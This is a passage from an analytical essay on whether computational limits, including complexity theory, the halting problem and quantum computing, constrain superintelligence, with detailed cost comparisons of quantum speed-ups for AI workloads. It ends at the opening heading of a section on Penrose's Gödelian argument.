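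The no-free-lunch theorems also seem to limit learning. They state that no learning method is better than any other when the results are averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight three-bit strings. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. A learner who has seen seven of the answers is left with two possible rules, which differ only on the last string. If all 256 rules are equally likely, every method of predicting the last answer will be right half the time.

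An even average over all possible rules is a poor model of the world, because almost all of them are patternless, little more than long lists of arbitrary answers. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules for 20-bit strings, and programs of up to a million bits could express fewer than one in 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them. Guerzhoy points out that a good model does exist for any particular computable rule. Whether learning works in our universe depends on what the universe is like, and it evidently works well enough for animals and people, who are subject to the same theorems.

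The halting problem is an even weaker basis for an argument against superintelligence, since Bostrom's definition does not require a machine to solve it. Machines can also help settle whether a particular program halts. For example, a program could search for a flat map that needs more than four colours to keep neighbouring regions distinct, and stop if it found one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that no such map exists, so this program would never stop.

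### Do shared limits keep machines at the human level?

Branwen's essay is a response to a broader argument from complexity theory. According to this argument, most important problems are so hard that even the best reasoner can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Because the rewards would also be only slightly larger, AI would make little difference. Branwen reconstructs the argument in several steps, partly from earlier writing by Ramez Naam, and rejects most of the steps.

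Naam gave a numerical version. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort, and that a team of people has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. If the AI does twice the team's work in the same time, it can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% of its own. Each generation would therefore be less intelligent than the one before.

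Branwen objects that this holds resources fixed. Two copies of the AI could do four times the team's work, assuming they cooperated perfectly, and design a mind equal to themselves. Ten copies could reach a level of about 4.5. Copying would help much less if the difficulty grew exponentially, because each doubling of effort would add only a fixed amount of intelligence. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, or whether a single number can describe intelligence.

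The essay also lists ways around a hard problem. A reasoner can accept a good approximation, as the travelling-salesman programs do, or change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way follows lines painted on the floor. Two reasoners with the same theoretical limits can also differ enormously in speed and memory, which complexity theory leaves out by design. With a million times more computing, a reasoner can handle problems a thousand times larger if the steps grow as n², but if they grow as 2ⁿ, the extra computing adds only about 20 to n.

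Even small advantages can matter if they accumulate. An investor who does 1% better than a rival every week is 68% ahead after a year. Branwen thinks any one of these objections is enough to defeat the argument. The argument does fail if one step is false, but its conclusion could still be true of some kinds of work. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in the starting measurements grow so quickly that much better measurements add only a few days to a reliable forecast.

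The main weakness of the argument is that the limits apply to people as well. They could keep machines at the human level only if people were already close to the limits. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that to defeat humanity, robots would need only better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve NP problems. Chess and Go are hard in this sense when generalised to larger boards, yet machines overtook the best players at both without finding a fast way to play perfectly.

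Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or restore the climate. How far it could surpass people would depend on the task. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better, but the best chess programs beat world champions and still do not play perfectly.

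## Quantum computers and the limits of computation

Quantum computers might replace ordinary chips if those stop improving, and some writers expect them to supply the computing power for a superintelligence. Grabowska and Gunia (2024) argue in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* that this expectation depends on the misconception that quantum computers can perform hypercomputation, which means computing what no Turing machine can.

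Some of these writers were more cautious than Grabowska and Gunia suggest. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mentions the idea only in a note, as something to consider in the longer term. He estimated that a machine would need 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second to match a brain, and expected ordinary supercomputers to reach that by 2024 at the latest. Goertzel (2013), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, lists "maybe quantum computing" alongside technologies such as robotics and genetic engineering. He thought existing hardware might already be enough for AGI.

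### Superposition and entanglement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition of the two, in which each has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex. When the qubit is measured, the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's magnitude, and the probabilities add up to 1. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so the original amplitudes are lost.

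Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose both qubits start at 0. An operation called a Hadamard gate puts the first into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. A second operation then flips the second qubit if the first is 1, as the reversible gate described earlier does with ordinary bits. The pair is now in the state

(1/√2)|00⟩ + (1/√2)|11⟩

A measurement gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time, but never 01 or 10. The qubits are entangled, which means that their joint state cannot be described by giving each qubit a state of its own. If the first qubit had amplitudes a and b for 0 and 1, and the second had c and d, the pair's amplitudes for 00, 01, 10 and 11 would be ac, ad, bc and bd. Because 01 never occurs, ad would have to be zero, so a or d would be zero. But then ac or bd would also be zero, which would rule out 00 or 11.

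Two coins that somebody had secretly set to match would also agree every time. But if we apply a Hadamard gate to both qubits before measuring them, entangled qubits still always agree, while qubits that were already both 0 or both 1 would agree only half the time. In the entangled pair, the positive and negative amplitudes for 01 and 10 cancel. Physicists call this interference, and quantum algorithms use it to make wrong answers cancel and right ones more likely.

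Every extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so n qubits have 2ⁿ. For 300 qubits that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. In *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, Preskill (2012) compares a typical entangled state to a 100-page book whose information is almost all in the correlations between its pages, so someone who read ten pages would learn almost nothing.

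### How much information qubits can give

It is tempting to think that 300 qubits can do the work of 2³⁰⁰ ordinary computers. One obstacle is a theorem that Alexander Holevo published in 1973, which implies that measuring n qubits can reveal at most n bits of information. Suppose a sender chooses message x with probability pₓ and puts the qubits into a state ρₓ that represents it. However the receiver measures them, the information gained about the message is at most

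S(ρ) − Σ pₓS(ρₓ)

Here ρ is the average of the states the sender might have used, and S is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of n qubits is between 0 and n, so the result is at most n.

An example with two qubits shows why there is a limit. One measurement can reliably distinguish the states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Any fifth state has some amplitude on at least one of these four, so the measurement will sometimes give the same result for both. If the sender picks one of eight messages at random and encodes it in two qubits, the receiver can identify it at most half the time, which is no better than with two ordinary bits.

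Grabowska and Gunia conclude from Holevo's theorem that there is no reason to expect quantum algorithms to solve all NP problems efficiently. But the theorem only limits the length of an answer, and hard problems can have short answers. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit, and 700 bits are enough to write down the shortest tour of a hundred cities. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time, and its answers are short too. The theorem rules out reading 2ⁿ answers out of a superposition, but a quantum computer might still find one valuable answer quickly.

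The theorem also doesn't mean that n bits can always replace n qubits. *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources* (Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that can be done with 12 qubits but requires far more than 12 bits of ordinary memory. A quantum computer prepared an approximation of a random 12-qubit state, and its controls then applied a randomly chosen measurement. The goal was to produce 12-bit strings that were likely results of that measurement. Over 10,000 trials, the machine scored 0.427 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect machine scores about 1.

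The researchers proved that an ordinary device would need to carry at least 62 bits from the first stage to the second to do as well, even after a generous allowance for chance, and showed that 382 bits would be enough. Each trial still produces only 12 bits, as Holevo's theorem requires. But the stored state has to work for any of a huge number of measurements, and an ordinary memory needs extra bits to cover them all. The advantage grows quickly with size, and 26 nearly perfect qubits would do a task that takes at least 1.1 million ordinary bits.

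### Quantum computers and the halting problem

A Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer. It lists the 2ⁿ amplitudes that describe n qubits, updates them after every operation, and squares their magnitudes to get the probability of each result. A quantum computer therefore cannot solve the halting problem, because a Turing machine could then solve it by simulating the quantum computer, and Turing proved that no Turing machine can. The simulation is very slow, however, and needs a lot of memory. Storing the amplitudes of 50 qubits takes about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and every further qubit doubles the amount.

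An amplitude can have infinitely many digits, but nobody can read them all. Estimating a probability to k binary digits by repeatedly preparing and measuring a qubit takes about 4ᵏ attempts, so 20 digits would take about a trillion. This answers the possible objection that, because of those digits, a single qubit might hold more information than any Turing machine could process. According to Grabowska and Gunia, several proposals for hypercomputation start from this idea.

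The later digits also have little effect on the result, because rounding errors in a quantum computation grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. In a computation of a million steps, an error of one part in a billion at each step changes the final state by at most one part in a thousand. A simulation with a finite number of digits can therefore be as accurate as needed.

Other proposals for hypercomputation involve time loops or machines that finish infinitely many steps in a finite time. Grabowska and Gunia cite the logician Martin Davis, who pointed out that such schemes usually assume something infinite, often without stating it. Grabowska and Gunia rely on the modest physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical device can. Because this is a claim about nature, nobody can prove it by mathematics alone, and a single working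 hypercomputer would refute it. The thesis sets no limit on speed, so it does not rule out quantum computers that are much faster than ordinary ones.

Physics gives some support to the thesis. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. Bremermann's limit is the maximum rate at which matter can process information, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Sandberg (2018) describes the related Margolus-Levitin limit. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its original state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter, with E = mc², this allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ changes a second.

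These limits give reason to doubt that a machine could have infinite memory or speed, but they are far above what a brain seems to need. In an essay in the same collection as Goertzel's, Hans Moravec uses Bekenstein's work to estimate that the mass and volume of a hydrogen atom could hold about a megabyte. He thinks fewer than 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to encode the equivalent of a brain. At that density, 10¹⁵ bits would take about 125 million atoms.

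The physical limit on computing speed is no obstacle to a superintelligence either. Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply that a detailed simulation of a brain needs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. Even if each operation took a billion changes of state, the Margolus-Levitin limit would let one kilogram of matter run a billion billion such simulations, though nobody knows how to build a machine anywhere near that limit.

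### Why a faster search is still slow

A quantum computer might still help by solving computable problems much faster. BQP, short for bounded-error quantum polynomial time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error. Running the computation 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces that chance to below one in a thousand.

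BQP contains all of P, because a quantum computer can do any ordinary computation without much extra work. It also contains factoring, when phrased as a yes-or-no question such as whether a number has a divisor below 1,000. No one knows a polynomial-time method for factoring on an ordinary computer, but Preskill notes that nobody has proved that none exists. BQP and P could therefore be the same, though most experts doubt it.

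It is also unknown whether BQP contains all of NP. A quantum computer can put every candidate solution into a superposition and check them all in one operation, but measuring the result would return a random candidate. The computer has to make the right one more likely before the measurement. In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to do this, and two qubits are enough to demonstrate it.

Suppose only the third of the four candidates, 10, is right. All four amplitudes start at 1/2. The check reverses the sign of the right candidate's amplitude, which gives 1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, with an average of 1/4. The next operation reflects every amplitude about the average, so a becomes 2 × 1/4 − a. The amplitudes are now 0, 0, 1, 0, and a measurement will certainly give 10. This takes one check, while an ordinary search might need three.

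Grover's method takes roughly √N rounds to search N candidates, because each amplitude starts at 1/√N and each early round adds about 2/√N to the correct candidate's amplitude. For candidates of 100 bits, that means about 10¹⁵ rounds instead of 10³⁰ checks. At a billion rounds a second, far faster than any real quantum computer, the search would take ten days instead of 40 trillion years. But for 200 bits, it would take over 30 trillion years. Grover's method roughly doubles the length of solution that a search can handle, but the time still grows exponentially with length.

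Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, showed that a quantum computer needs at least on the order of √N queries to search N candidates if it treats the problem as a black box that reveals only whether a candidate is right. Suppose the computer makes T queries to a box for which no candidate is right. Each query can be a superposition of candidates, but its squared amplitudes add up to 1, so they total T over all the queries. At least one candidate's share of that total is therefore at most T/N. If that candidate were made the right answer, the computer's final state would change by at most about 2T/√N. Measurement cannot reliably detect this change until T is close to √N.

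Unlike black boxes, though, real problems can have structure that an algorithm can use. Shor's algorithm is fast because factoring contains a repeating pattern that interference can reveal. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* concludes only that no "brute-force" quantum algorithm can solve NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, in polynomial time, which leaves open whether a cleverer algorithm could. *Theory of quantum computation* explains that experts doubt it, partly because they think solving these problems is essentially a search without structure.

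Even before the algorithm announced in October 2026, ordinary methods could solve 3-SAT faster than a plain Grover search by using the problem's structure. They took about 1.31ⁿ steps, compared with 1.41ⁿ for Grover. All these methods still take far longer than polynomial time, and nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum method.

In one part of their paper, Grabowska and Gunia treat it as a conjecture that quantum algorithms cannot solve the hardest NP problems. Elsewhere they write that quantum algorithms "certainly cannot solve" them, which nobody has proved. They also claim that BQP and NP do not overlap. This is wrong, because both classes contain factoring and every problem in P.

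### Does superintelligence need hypercomputation?

Grabowska and Gunia's main argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Creating a superintelligence depends on increasing computing power.
2. To produce a superintelligence, this growth would have to go beyond what a Turing machine can compute and make intractable problems easy.
3. Quantum computers cannot do the first of these things, and there is no good evidence that they can do the second.
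4. Quantum computers therefore cannot contribute to the creation of a superintelligence.

The third premise is well supported, but the second is doubtful. Grabowska and Gunia say only that it "seems" to be true. They cite Goertzel to support it, although he thought existing computers might be enough for AGI. They also admit that researchers who discuss superintelligence do not usually mention hypercomputation.

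The second premise seems plausible partly because Grabowska and Gunia misuse the term "quantum supremacy". Preskill introduced it for the point at which quantum computers can do things that ordinary computers can't, and in Quanta Magazine's *Why I Called It ‘Quantum Supremacy’* (2019) he stressed that the tasks need not be useful. He meant tasks that would take ordinary computers too much time or too many resources, such as factoring very large numbers. Grabowska and Gunia use the term for solving problems that were thought unsolvable and going beyond Turing's limit. They also write that before Shor, no machine could factor numbers in finite time, but trying one divisor after another always finishes in finite time.

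This confusion leads them to say that quantum supremacy does not appear feasible. Whether a machine has achieved it in Preskill's sense depends on the best ordinary method for the same task. When Google claimed supremacy in 2019, it estimated that an ordinary supercomputer would take 10,000 years to do the task. IBM replied that its Summit supercomputer could do it too, according to Los Angeles Times' *Google claims ‘quantum supremacy’* (2019). The blogger amithagar reports in *Seven Years Ago Google’s Quantum Computer Solved a Useless Problem* that better methods later cut the estimate to about six seconds on Frontier. Such improvements cannot overturn the 12-qubit result because the researchers proved how much ordinary memory the task needs. But the experiment demonstrated a saving in memory on an artificial task, which has nothing to do with hypercomputation.

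We also can't infer from a limit on all computers how intelligent a computer can be. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, people cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't, so the difference in intelligence between a chimpanzee and the best human mathematician does not require hypercomputation. Grabowska and Gunia don't explain why a further difference of that size would require it, which they would need to do to support their second premise.

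There is also no evidence that human intelligence needs hypercomputation. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that it does, but human behaviour alone could never prove him right. Everything a person says and does in a lifetime makes a finite record, which some Turing machine could reproduce, if only from an enormous stored table. Such a table would be useless as a design for an intelligent machine, but it means that no finite record of behaviour requires an uncomputable process. Grabowska and Gunia are right that nobody has proved the mind to be computable, but an uncomputable mind would be as much a problem for ordinary computers as for quantum ones.

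The paper claims in its introduction that quantum computers "cannot contribute" to a superintelligence, but in its abstract only that a superintelligence will not come "solely through quantum technologies". The argument supports the weaker claim in the abstract. Quantum computers do not speed up thinking in general, so anyone who expects them to produce a superintelligence has to say which problem they would solve faster and by what algorithm. But even a quadratic speedup on a useful problem would be a contribution, if the machines were cheap and fast enough.

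Grabowska and Gunia accept that a superintelligence could exist, and their argument gives no reason to think building one would require a quantum computer. The leading AI systems all run on ordinary chips, and by Carlsmith's central estimate, one of these chips is already fast enough to match a human brain.

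## Quantum speed-ups weighed against their cost

Training and running an AI model consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. A quantum computer can do this arithmetic, but far more slowly than a conventional chip. If it performed 100,000 reliable operations a second, each equivalent to one FLOP, a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of a leading run in 2026, would take about 60 trillion years. Quantum operations are also unlikely to become faster than a conventional chip's, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a workshop held under the US National Quantum Initiative. Any quantum advantage therefore has to come from algorithms that need far fewer operations.

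### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Grover's algorithm is the most widely applicable candidate. It reduces a search from N steps to about √N, a quadratic speed-up that is close to the best possible for a search without structure. This could be useful for AI systems, which do a lot of searching, such as for a proof or a good move in a game.

Suppose that a quantum computer performs 10⁵ reliable operations a second, that one chip performs 10¹⁵, and that checking a candidate takes one operation on either. A search that takes the quantum computer M steps takes the chip M². They finish at the same moment if

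M ÷ 10⁵ = M² ÷ 10¹⁵

This gives M = 10¹⁰ and a break-even time of 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. The chip is faster for any shorter search. Ordinary searches are also easy to divide among many chips, because each can check its own portion of the candidates. Against 100,000 chips, M rises to 10¹⁵ and the break-even time to 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 300 years.

Most of the simplifications here favour the quantum computer. Any useful check takes more than one operation, and if it takes a thousand on both machines, the break-even time against one chip grows from 28 hours to about three years. The comparison also assumes that the chip searches blindly, although good ordinary methods often find shortcuts. However, comparing the cluster with only one quantum computer favours the cluster. With 100,000 quantum computers as well, the break-even time would return to 28 hours, but each would have to be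 about as cheap as a chip. Extra quantum computers help less than extra chips do, because dividing the candidates among a hundred of them cuts the search time to a tenth, not a hundredth.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, give a general formula. If one check takes time t(Q) on the quantum computer and t(C) on an ordinary processor, and parallel processors make the ordinary search S times faster, the break-even time is

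t(Q)² × S ÷ t(C)

The break-even time grows with the square of the time each quantum operation takes, so a quantum computer that is ten times slower has to run a hundred times longer before it overtakes a classical one. Babbush and colleagues at Google expected a quantum computer to perform about 6,000 reliable logic operations a second. For a check of only 100 operations, they calculated a break-even time of 2.4 hours against a single processor core and about ten months against 3,000 cores. A single core is far slower than an AI chip. They also considered a real method called simulated annealing, which improves a solution through random changes. On a problem with 512 variables, the quantum version would overtake one core after 320 days.

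In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) imagined a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits. They asked how complicated each check could be if the computer had to overtake a single chip within a million seconds, or about 12 days. The table compares their answers with the annealing example, this time against processors that make the ordinary method a million times faster. Annealing has only a quadratic speed-up, so its last two rows are hypothetical.

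| Speed-up | Ordinary steps for M quantum steps | 16-bit multiplications allowed per check (Hoefler and colleagues) | Break-even time for annealing (Babbush and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | M² | 0.2 | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | M³ | 45,800 | 40 days |
| Quartic | M⁴ | 2.8 million | 4.9 hours |

With an allowance of 0.2 multiplications, a Grover search whose check used just one would have to run for about two months to overtake a classical search. The image classifier in Carlsmith's example uses around 10⁹ operations per picture. At the rates Hoefler and colleagues assume, a Grover search that ran such a network at every step would need something like 100 million years to overtake a classical one.

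Both groups conclude that quadratic speed-ups are not enough and that quartic ones could be. But few quartic speed-ups are known, and most proposed uses in machine learning offer quadratic ones.

### Why reliable operations are slow

Good physical qubits make about one error in every thousand operations. At that rate, only about one run in 22,000 would complete 10,000 operations without an error, and useful programs need billions of operations. A quantum computer therefore has to spread each logical qubit over many physical ones and correct errors continually.

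Measuring the data directly would destroy the superposition. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) explains that the machine instead entangles extra qubits with the data and measures only those. The results help identify the error without revealing the stored value, and an ordinary computer works out the correction. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable.

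Error correction also slows the logic down. The Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1, is the usual building block for ordinary logic on a quantum computer. In the surface code, a leading error-correction method that arranges qubits in a grid, the machine cannot apply this gate directly, so it has to prepare and purify a special quantum state for each use. Babbush and colleagues estimate that this takes about 165 rounds of error correction at a microsecond each. A few transistors do a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond. Counting both time and hardware, they put the difference at about ten orders of magnitude.

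If better engineering made Toffoli gates a thousand times faster, the quantum version of annealing would break even in 7.7 hours instead of 880 years against processors that speed up the ordinary method a thousandfold. Babbush and colleagues thought that making the gates this fast would probably take a major breakthrough.

### Getting data in and answers out

The quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagine reads about a billion bits a second, since each of its 10,000 qubits can take in at most one bit every 10 microseconds. An ordinary chip reads 10,000 times faster. A training set of ten trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so one pass over it would take the quantum computer about 44 hours and the chip 16 seconds.

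Loading the data once would take a tolerable two days, but many quantum algorithms consult the data repeatedly, each time in superposition. If an algorithm consulted it 10,000 times and needed a full pass each time, loading would take 50 years. Loading also removes the advantage of searching a database with Grover's algorithm. The search takes √N steps, but reading in the records takes N, and an ordinary computer could check each record as it arrived.

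A quantum random-access memory, or QRAM, would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in one superposed query. But it would need constant error correction. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that the ordinary processors needed to sustain the QRAM could often do the whole task themselves.

Similar difficulties affect quantum linear algebra, which once seemed the most promising route to faster machine learning. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. It stores the unknowns in amplitudes, so 40 qubits can represent a trillion of them, and under the right conditions its running time grows with the logarithm of their number.

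Scott Aaronson set out those conditions in 2015. The computer must quickly turn the known side of the equations into a quantum state. It must also apply the table of coefficients efficiently, which may be possible if, for example, most of them are zero. The equations must be well-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution. The user must want only a summary of the solution, because reading out a trillion values would take at least a trillion steps. Training a language model fits these conditions badly, because its data come from outside the computer, most of its parameters are not zero, and its developers need to know all of them.

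Some apparent speed-ups disappeared when researchers found better ordinary algorithms. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, found one that eliminated the apparent exponential advantage of a quantum method for recommending products to customers. The quantum method relied on a data structure that made it easy to load a list of numbers as amplitudes. Tang realised that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares.

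Such samples let a program estimate the product of two long lists x and y, which is the sum of all the terms xᵢyᵢ. Let X be the sum of the squares of the entries in x. The program picks position i with probability xᵢ²/X and records X × yᵢ/xᵢ. The average of the recorded values approaches the product. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is at most about 1% of the largest product possible for lists with the same sums of squares, whether the lists have a thousand entries or a trillion.

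Tang's method works when a few underlying patterns explain most of the data, as a few kinds of taste might explain what customers buy. Researchers have since found ordinary counterparts to several other quantum algorithms, a process called dequantization. This doesn't always remove the whole quantum advantage. Zhao and colleagues note that a polynomial speed-up remains for recommendations, but it has to make up for the slow operations described above.

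### Training quantum neural networks

Another proposal is to replace the neural network with a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable settings. An ordinary computer measures how changing each setting affects the circuit's loss, then adjusts the settings to reduce the loss.

The loss may barely change when the circuit's parameters are adjusted. *Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (2024) explains that on a "barren plateau", the slope of the loss shrinks exponentially as the circuit grows. Suppose the typical slope halves with every two extra qubits. Because measurements are random, the number of runs needed to detect a slope is roughly one divided by its square, or 2ⁿ for n qubits. For 50 qubits that is about 10¹⁵ runs. At a thousand runs a second, a single adjustment would take some 36,000 years.

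Plateaus arise partly because n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is also why people hoped these circuits would be powerful. Circuits with more structure can avoid plateaus, but an ordinary computer can often simulate them. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) suggests that this trade-off may hold for all natural families of such circuits. The known exceptions are artificial, such as circuits that imitate Shor's factoring algorithm.

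This trade-off has not been proved. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) warns that the absence of a plateau does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate, although it claims no quantum advantage. The method in *Taming Barren Plateaus in Arbitrary Parameterized Quantum Circuits without Sacrificing Expressibility* (2025) is meant to work for any parameterized quantum circuit. It is not known whether an ordinary computer can simulate such circuits on average. Even a circuit that is both trainable and hard to simulate might not learn anything useful.

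Quantum speed-ups are also limited in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Grover's algorithm requires the system to test many actions in one superposition, but a robot's surroundings or a human user can respond to only one action at a time. A simulated game could run inside the quantum computer, but every simulated move would then require quantum operations. If playing one game took a million operations, the 28-hour break-even time against a single chip would rise to about 3,200 years.

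### Where quantum computers could help

Hoefler and colleagues expect the greatest benefit in chemistry and materials science. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, so describing one exactly can require exponentially many amplitudes, which qubits represent directly. The input is short, and so is the answer, such as the energy of a reaction. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broadly useful calculations need 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations. At 10⁵ operations a second, these calculations would take between three hours and four months. The results might help AI indirectly, by leading to better chips or by providing training data for ordinary models of chemistry.

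Researchers have also proved that quantum computers have advantages in learning under restrictive conditions. One proof, by Liu and colleagues, concerns data whose labels depend on the discrete logarithm, a problem that Shor's algorithm can solve quickly. A quantum computer can learn to predict the labels, while no fast ordinary method does much better than guessing, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers. According to *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), it is still unknown whether natural data can give a similar advantage. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (2025) covers more realistic distributions, but requires the examples to be supplied as quantum states. *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) proves an exponential advantage in identifying quantum functions, under an assumption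 about complexity classes. Such results could matter for data from quantum experiments, but text and photographs are not quantum data.

Zhao and colleagues, who include Preskill and other researchers at Google and the company Oratomic, make the strongest claim about ordinary data. They prove that a small quantum computer can do three tasks that an ordinary computer can do only with exponentially more memory: solving linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and finding the main pattern in a large table.

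The method needs no QRAM. Suppose each of N items is labelled "yes" or "no", and the computer receives M randomly chosen examples. For each "yes", it rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by a small angle, πN/M, and then discards the example. Each item comes up about M/N times, so the rotations for a "yes" item add up to about π, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. Grover's algorithm uses this kind of check. The quantum state therefore accumulates the effect of the data, and the computer doesn't have to store the examples.

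Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews and on gene activity in blood cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits would match ordinary methods that need 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. They calculated these figures on ordinary computers because no quantum computer could run the method. Even the largest saving is modest in absolute terms. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which is less than the memory of a cheap phone.

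The memory savings would matter more for data too large for any ordinary memory, but the method does not reduce loading time. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips has about 8 million gigabytes of memory. At a billion bits a second, a quantum computer would need two years to read that much data once, and the method needs more examples as the number of queries grows. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice. An ordinary computer without enough memory does much worse, especially if the data keep changing. The guarantees also require suitably structured data, such as tables of mostly zeros, and do not cover training large neural networks.

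*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) adapted the method to current quantum computers and applied it to matching DNA sequences. The adapted method needed relatively few samples, but its circuits were still too long for any current device. Because current machines also need a complete program in advance, Markidis had to prepare the rotations on an ordinary computer, and the proof of a memory advantage does not apply to that version.

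### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, requires factoring a 2,048-bit number and is a useful measure of how far quantum hardware has to go. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) estimates that a quantum computer with fewer than a million physical qubits could do this in less than a week. In 2019 he and a co-author had estimated 20 million qubits and eight hours. The newer design uses about 1,540 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. Gidney assumes one error per thousand physical operations and a round of error correction every microsecond.

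Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing his assumptions about the hardware, which others have since done. *The Pinnacle Architecture*, a 2026 paper cited in *CUDA-Q Logical* (2026), puts the requirement at 100,000 physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), by researchers at Oratomic, lowers it further by using atoms that a machine can rearrange and codes that need fewer physical qubits for each logical one. The researchers estimate that a machine with 26,000 atoms could break P-256, another common form of encryption, in a few days, and that RSA-2048 would take 10 to 100 times longer. They write that the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits.

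Troyer and colleagues, who work for the quantum computing companies Microsoft Quantum and QOLAB, expect quantum computers to become useful at about 100 logical qubits with error rates near 10⁻¹⁰. Large chemistry calculations and codebreaking would need more than 1,000, with error rates of 10⁻¹⁵ or lower. They think such machines are in sight "for the next years".

Existing logical qubits are far less reliable. Google built one from 101 physical qubits, with an error rate of 0.143% per round of correction, according to *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026). The error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each step up in code size. If that continued, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would take 22 more steps and about 5,200 physical qubits for each logical one, so 100 logical qubits would need over half a million. Better physical qubits would greatly reduce the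 number needed. Gidney assumes 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit are enough to reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

Laboratories have demonstrated most of the necessary parts, but usually in separate experiments. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that Google's logical qubit only stored information, and that the team worked out the corrections afterwards. Quantinuum corrected errors during a computation, but on small codes. QuEra ran 48 logical qubits, but its machine detected errors without correcting them, and the researchers discarded the faulty runs. Discarding runs works only for short programs, because almost every run of a long one contains an error.

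In October 2026, *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026) reported addition by the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, so error-protected quantum computers have reached elementary arithmetic. The same month, another group demonstrated error suppression on an IBM machine available over the internet, in *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026).

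A quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 would still be poor at general searching. Gidney's design for such a machine produces a Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, or 40,000 a second. If each check took one gate, the machine would need about a week to overtake one chip that makes 10¹⁵ checks a second, and about 2,000 years to overtake 100,000 such chips.

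## Penrose and the quantum theory of the mind

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that human understanding is not a computation. He uses a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that mathematicians can see truths that no fixed algorithm can prove. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that this ability comes from quantum events inside neurons, which follow physical laws that nobody has discovered yet.

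If Penrose is right, no ordinary computer could reproduce human understanding, however fast. Standard quantum computers would fail too, because a Turing machine can simulate them. But the argument doesn't rule out every machine, because if brains use an uncomputable physical process, engineers might one day build a device that uses it too.

### The Gödelian argument

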